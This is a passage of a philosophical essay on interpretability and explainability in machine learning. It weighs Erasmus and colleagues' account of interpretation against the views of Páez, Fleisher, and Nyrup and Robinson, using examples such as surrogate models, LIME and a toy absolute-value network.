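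Beisbart and Räz could reply that the trace is only a detailed record of the behaviour that people want explained. But researchers also use it to check explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also have intermediate steps that match the network's activations (the numbers its units pass on) layer by layer. Suppose someone says that the small network squares its input and then takes the positive square root. This explanation always gives the right output, so the squared deviation would not reveal the mistake. The trace would, because for −3 the explanation goes through 9, and no unit in the network holds a 9.

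The compact proofs method of Gross and colleagues comes even closer to Erasmus and colleagues' definition. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The crudest proof consists of running the network on every input, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify it with the straightforward explanation. A good explanation allows a proof that takes less computation without weakening the guarantee much.

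For example, a brute-force proof that the small network returns the absolute value of every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000 takes 2,001 separate computations. The short proof that the network drops the sign needs only three cases: positive, negative and zero. We have replaced one explanation with a more understandable one, and the short proof shows how the two are related, which is what Erasmus and colleagues mean by interpretation. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

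Having the trace doesn't always tell researchers which interpretation to accept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount a case in which two research teams, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model but proposed incompatible mechanisms. Erasmus and colleagues require an interpretation to be more understandable than the original explanation. Both accounts could meet that requirement even though at least one must be wrong about the mechanism.

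Much of mechanistic interpretability also looks more like discovery than rewording. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook want researchers to borrow discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover how a whole system is organised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the features a network uses in its computations to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. Erasmus and colleagues can allow for some discovery, since in their own example somebody has to investigate the system to learn that v stands for radiologically white tissue.

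But Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly want to explain how networks generalise, meaning how they use regularities in their training data to handle new data. A trace of one computation doesn't explain that at all, and neither does a collection of traces, one for each input. Here Beisbart and Räz are right that researchers have a model to understand but no explanation to improve. Their objection therefore shows that interpretation doesn't always start from an explanation, although it sometimes does.

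### Who uses the distinction

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Erasmus and colleagues about bad explanations, but this is not evidence of influence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite *What is Interpretability?* in a footnote, with five other works, as an overview of interpretability research before mechanistic interpretability. They don't credit it when they define the straightforward explanation.

Beisbart and Räz engage with the account much more. They criticise its definition, list the account among several frameworks for organising the kinds of interpretability, and describe how it handles the contrast between local and global interpretability. They don't adopt it, and they doubt that all the frameworks can be reconciled.

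Others distinguish the two terms differently. Drawing on research in experimental psychology, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST 2021) treats interpretability and explainability as distinct requirements. In its report, to interpret an output is to relate it to the system's purpose and to users' goals, values and preferences. A patient might interpret "dense" in this sense by learning that dense tissue raises her risk of cancer and that she may want to discuss further screening. She doesn't need an explanation of how the network reached its result, so interpretation in this sense doesn't require a relation between two explanations.

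In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli (2022) is closer to Erasmus and colleagues, because he too treats interpretability as a property of explanations. But he says that XAI often produces interpretable explanations with no fuller, underlying explanation that is faithful to the network's computation. Many people regard this as a shortcoming, but Zerilli argues that it is broadly the right approach. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the fuller explanation exists even when nobody provides it, though Zerilli's defence of XAI doesn't depend on whether they are right.

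Räz (2024) has since developed a different scheme in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, a chapter written for the same volume as Buijsman's. Räz distinguishes types of interpretability by which part of machine learning we want to explain and which part we use to explain it. With the small network, for instance, we could explain the output by the input, the output by the weights, or the weights by the training data. Each of these is a single explanation with one explanandum and one explanans, so Räz can distinguish many kinds of interpretability without pairing one explanation with another.

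## Whether the aim should be understanding instead of explanation

Everyone in this debate wants people to understand neural networks, but they disagree about whether understanding requires a true explanation. Erasmus and colleagues think it does: "you just cannot understand things you cannot explain". They were arguing partly against Páez (2019), who advised researchers in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to stop looking for explanations of opaque networks and look for whatever helps people understand them.

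One of Páez's three reasons is that a scientific explanation requires getting at the truth, which Páez claims nobody can do for an opaque network. Páez repeats this claim in *Axe the X in XAI*. The 2019 paper attributes the problem partly to randomness, but the randomness is in how researchers select data and train the network, not in what the trained network does.

The other two reasons still hold even if every network has an explanation. Teachers expect a physics student to eventually master the best explanations in physics, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer to become an expert on the software they use. An explanation also isn't enough for trust, even when a system is accurate. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and people with different goals and stakes will decide differently on the same information.

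### Understanding without an explanation

Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is so, from objectual understanding, which is the grasp of a connected whole. Beisbart and Räz favour the second. Someone who has heard on the news that greenhouse gases are warming the planet knows why it is warming, but Páez thinks she doesn't understand why if she has no idea what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. To work that out, she would need to know something about how the atmosphere works. Páez therefore follows Stephen Grimm in treating explanatory understanding as objectual understanding on a small scale. On this view, a radiologist can't understand why a classifier called one mammogram dense without some grasp of the classifier.

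In *The Pragmatic Turn*, Páez relies mainly on Peter Lipton (2009) to argue that understanding doesn't require explanation. People learn about causes by observing and experimenting as well as by hearing explanations, and they can't always put what they learn into words. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, even if she can't explain it.

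Lipton's example is a problem for Erasmus and colleagues. We could reply that the person in the example has a tacit explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues can't easily say this, because they are concerned with "explanatory texts", meaning explanations as scientists give them.

It is less clear that the point carries over to networks. Suppose someone moves a slider that feeds numbers into the absolute-value network, and watches the output fall to 0 and rise again. She soon knows what output to expect at any setting, but she may not understand why the network gives it. Páez calls tinkering with a system an obvious source of causal knowledge, but later says that users who vary a model's inputs form only weak generalisations, because real counterfactual reasoning requires knowing how the model works.

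If Erasmus and colleagues gave up the condition that understanding requires an explanation, they could still say that people have explanations they don't understand, because that claim rests on their other condition, that understanding depends partly on the person. But their account of interpretation would cover less of XAI. Some methods, for example, show a doctor the past cases that a model treats as most similar to the new one. This may help her understand the result, since doctors often reason from case studies, but the cases are neither a deduction nor a mechanism. If they help her understand without giving her an explanation, showing them to her isn't interpretation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense.

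### Success in using a system

Philosophers often say that to understand something is to "grasp" how its parts are related, but it is hard to test whether someone has grasped this. In the later chapter, Páez follows Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski in treating understanding as an ability. A person understands a system to the extent that she can use what she knows about it, for example to predict what it would do in different circumstances, repair it, profit from it or game it. There is no single benchmark for understanding, and standards change. In the seventeenth century, physicists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton's success they took action at a distance as the model of intelligibility.

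Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require the person's inferences to be correct. Páez doubts that understanding has to meet such a strict standard of truth, partly because nobody can check many claims about what would have happened. That is a good point about economies, but it is weak when applied to networks, because we can rerun a network on a changed input. For example, we can darken part of an image and see how the density classifier's output changes. It is harder to say what would have happened if a loan applicant had earned more, since she might also have had smaller debts. Páez rightly complains that many counterfactual methods change one input while holding the others fixed. But the difficulty here is in working out how her income would have affected her debts, and the bank's network doesn't make that any harder.

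Páez thinks surrogate models are the best way to give people this kind of ability. A user can follow a different branch of a small decision tree to see what would have changed the result. One of Páez's examples is a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which Letham and colleagues published in 2015. The list was about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use, and it did about as well as a support vector machine, a standard machine learning model. However, this example doesn't support surrogates, because Letham and colleagues built their rules from the data to predict strokes, not to imitate another model. A hospital would use the rules in place of an opaque model, so there would be no opaque model for the rules to help anyone understand.

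It is also unclear what kind of understanding a real surrogate gives. In *The Pragmatic Turn*, Páez says surrogates give objectual understanding of a network, and warns researchers not to settle for functional understanding. We understand functionally why an alarm clock rings if we know its owner set it to wake her, and mechanistically if we know a circuit closed. For a network, functional understanding covers its purpose and how its outputs vary with its inputs.

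The branches of the crude four-interval tree for the absolute-value network correspond to ranges of inputs, not to hidden units. Someone who learns the tree knows roughly how the outputs vary but nothing about how the network produces them, which looks like functional understanding. Páez describes surrogates better in the later chapter, where he says that they resemble their targets in function. But one of the earlier warnings still applies: a tree that matches a classifier on last year's images may stop matching it when the hospital buys a new scanner.

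### Idealized models

Páez admits that surrogates are false but thinks they can be "true enough", a phrase from Catherine Elgin. A model is true enough if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. For example, a subway map can get the distances between stations wrong as long as it gets the lines and intersections right.

Others think that a false surrogate is only a rationalization. Babic and colleagues argue that its reasons may have nothing to do with what produced the original prediction, so it provides only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates compute different functions from the networks they model and sometimes give different answers. Fleisher argues that they can still provide significant understanding, because successful scientific models have the same faults. For example, the ideal gas law treats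 molecules as if they never interacted, and one model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually.

Fleisher's main example is LIME. To explain how a network classifies an image, LIME runs the network on many copies of the image with different parts greyed out, fits a simple linear model to the results, and shows the parts that mattered most in that model.

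Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies serve the same purposes as idealizations in science. They make the model simple enough for people to follow. They also show what makes no important difference, as when the gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero or LIME greys out the unimportant parts of the image. Finally, they direct attention to the patterns people care about. The bat model leaves out real influences on evolution so that biologists can see the long-term benefits of sharing, and LIME ignores large changes to the input so that a loan applicant can learn which small changes would have made a difference.

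The best evidence for Fleisher's view comes from a classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. LIME's linear model works nothing like the classifier, but it revealed that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background, which its developers would want to know.

The comparison with the gas law is weaker. Physicists have independent reasons to think that molecules interact, and they know roughly when they can ignore the interactions. A doctor looking at a greyed-out region may have only LIME's output to rely on. Near the input −3, for example, the best linear model of the absolute-value network is g(x) = −x. This model is right for every negative input and wrong for every positive one. For 2, it gives −2, while the network gives 2. Someone who knows where the model stops working has learned something true about the network. Without that knowledge, they will be wrong about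 half of the inputs.

Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP sometimes identify different features as most important, and that successful uses may be rare so far. Fleisher concludes only that there is no objection in principle to such methods, which seems right. Fleisher also wants to keep explanation. On this account, understanding is the basic notion, and we can achieve it by grasping an explanation, which consists of information about causal patterns.

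### Whether a false surrogate explains

False surrogates are a particular problem for Erasmus and colleagues, who count distillation as interpretation. A distilled tree must therefore be an explanation on their account, but a deductive-nomological explanation needs true premises.

For inputs from −4 to −2, the four-interval tree's rule is that the network outputs 3. Together with the input −3, this rule entails the correct output. But the rule is false, because the network outputs 4 for −4, so the deduction is valid but not sound. Páez concludes that surrogates never qualify as explanations by Erasmus and colleagues' standard, and quotes Cynthia Rudin's argument that if a surrogate were completely faithful, we wouldn't need the original model.

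Erasmus and colleagues can avoid this problem because they allow an interpretans to include additional premises. We can add that the tree is never off by more than 1, so the output for −3 must be between 2 and 4. This doesn't explain why the output was exactly 3, but people who use a classifier mostly care about the class. Suppose a system reports "large" whenever the network's output is above 1.5. Since the output for −3 is at least 2, we have a sound explanation of why it reported "large". The same method fails for −1.8, because we can infer only that the output is between 0 and 2.

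A surrogate can explain a classification if its error is smaller than the distance to the cut-off, so Páez's conclusion is too strong. However, this requires a guaranteed limit on the error, which neither a low average error nor close agreement on a sample of inputs provides. Without one, Erasmus and colleagues have to either deny that the surrogate is an interpretans or relax the requirement of truth.

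### Explanations for an audience

Pragmatists about explanation, such as Angela Potochnik, hold that an explanation has to suit its audience. On this view, a derivation with 11 million weights doesn't explain anything to a patient who can't follow it.

Erasmus and colleagues answer that their view already leaves room for context, since we can choose whichever of the four models suits our aims. This won't help a patient who can't follow any of them. They add that pragmatists accept the common structure of explanandum, explanans and a process that connects them, so a pragmatist could adapt their account of interpretation. That is true, but it isn't an argument against pragmatism. Their most important answer is that complexity harms understanding but not explanation. This is a good reason to keep the distinction, though a pragmatist could express it as a distinction between correct information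 and information that a particular person can use.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, develop such a view for medical AI. They say that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them the information they need to draw the inferences required for some purpose. The purpose comes from the conversation in which someone calls the system explainable, and the audience needn't share it. For example, if Mo's fridge breaks and he says that Jill understands it, he is right only if she can repair it, whether or not she wants to.

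Nyrup and Robinson apply this definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. Song and colleagues, who built the model, reported 88 per cent accuracy on data from outside the training set. The model is a linear function of nine features, including the patient's age and activity in known areas of the brain. Nyrup and Robinson judge it highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier research. Deciding whether to deploy it and using it to reason about a patient are separate purposes with their own requirements.

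Nyrup and Robinson list complexity among the things that can make a system less explainable. This conflicts with the indefeasibility thesis mostly in wording. Where they would say that a network isn't explainable to a patient, Erasmus and colleagues would say that she can't understand its explanation.

Nyrup and Robinson disagree with Erasmus and colleagues about false explanations. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma. The relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness. Nyrup and Robinson accept that facts about the stars could then be a good explanation. They reply that truth matters in most medical conversations, and that offering relatives only a coherent story is open to ethical criticism. This gives the right result in practice, but Erasmus and colleagues can reject the astrological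 explanation more simply, because the stars had nothing to do with the prediction.

Some apparent differences between audiences are differences between questions. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a developer and a regulator who read the same chart of important features and disagree about whether it explains anything. It proposes a record of each decision that answers several legitimate questions and shows where the answers diverge. Erasmus and colleagues could accept this without becoming pragmatists. If the developer asks why one image was "dense" and the regulator asks why the classifier makes more errors for one group of women, they have different explananda, and an answer to one question can fail to answer the other no matter who reads it.

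Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues have since revised the framework in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (2026). They now treat explaining as an interaction instead of a transfer of information, and give examples from feature attribution, interface design and classroom teaching. They still care whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but they also judge it by how well it fits people's goals, tools and circumstances. This takes them further from Erasmus and colleagues, who are interested in the text an explainer produces rather than the activity of explaining.

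### Testing what people understand

If understanding is an ability, researchers can test for it. Páez relies on several experiments, including one by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) on a system that gives advice. They tested whether participants could identify the factor that decided the system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Participants who saw only counterfactuals, which describe how the advice would have differed if the circumstances had, did no better on either test than participants who saw no explanation. Seeing rules helped participants identify the decisive factor, but not predict the advice.

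Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. They found that the maps gave participants "very limited help" in predicting the network's output for new images.

Páez concludes that people need a general model of a system, not just information about single cases. An older study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) supports this, since rules from decision trees produced better understanding and more trust than counterfactuals did. But van der Waa and colleagues' results also pose a problem for Páez, because rules didn't improve people's ability to predict what a system would do in new situations, which Páez treats as a central part of understanding.

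Researchers also know little about which surrogates people find easiest to use. *The Pragmatic Turn* cites an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) in which 51 graduate business students did better with decision tables than with trees or rules. Páez considers the experiment of limited use because the models were extremely simple and all the participants were business students. A 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations reported user studies.

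In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) studied how AI novices reason with explanations, interviewing 8 focus groups and 12 individuals as they used the explanations they were given to work through a task. The groups could pool their thinking but relied heavily on social dynamics, while the individuals were more focused but had nobody to discuss the explanations with. These findings fit Erasmus and colleagues' view that understanding depends on more than the explanation, although the interviews don't measure whether people can predict what a system will do.

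Prediction tests also need careful design. The density classifier usually agreed with expert readings, so a radiologist who guessed that it would always agree with her might predict it well without knowing how it works. A comparison group that sees no explanation helps separate what people learned from the explanation from what they already knew. Including images that the classifier gets wrong would also help.

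Even a well-designed test can't settle what "explanation" means. Suppose participants read a correct derivation of one classification and then can't predict the next. Páez could agree with Erasmus and colleagues that the derivation didn't help the participants understand the classifier, and still disagree with them about whether it was an explanation. A high score wouldn't settle the question either, because someone could get full marks on a test of the whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 by memorising the absolute-value network's output for each one. We would have to decide what an explanation is before we could say whether that person had one.
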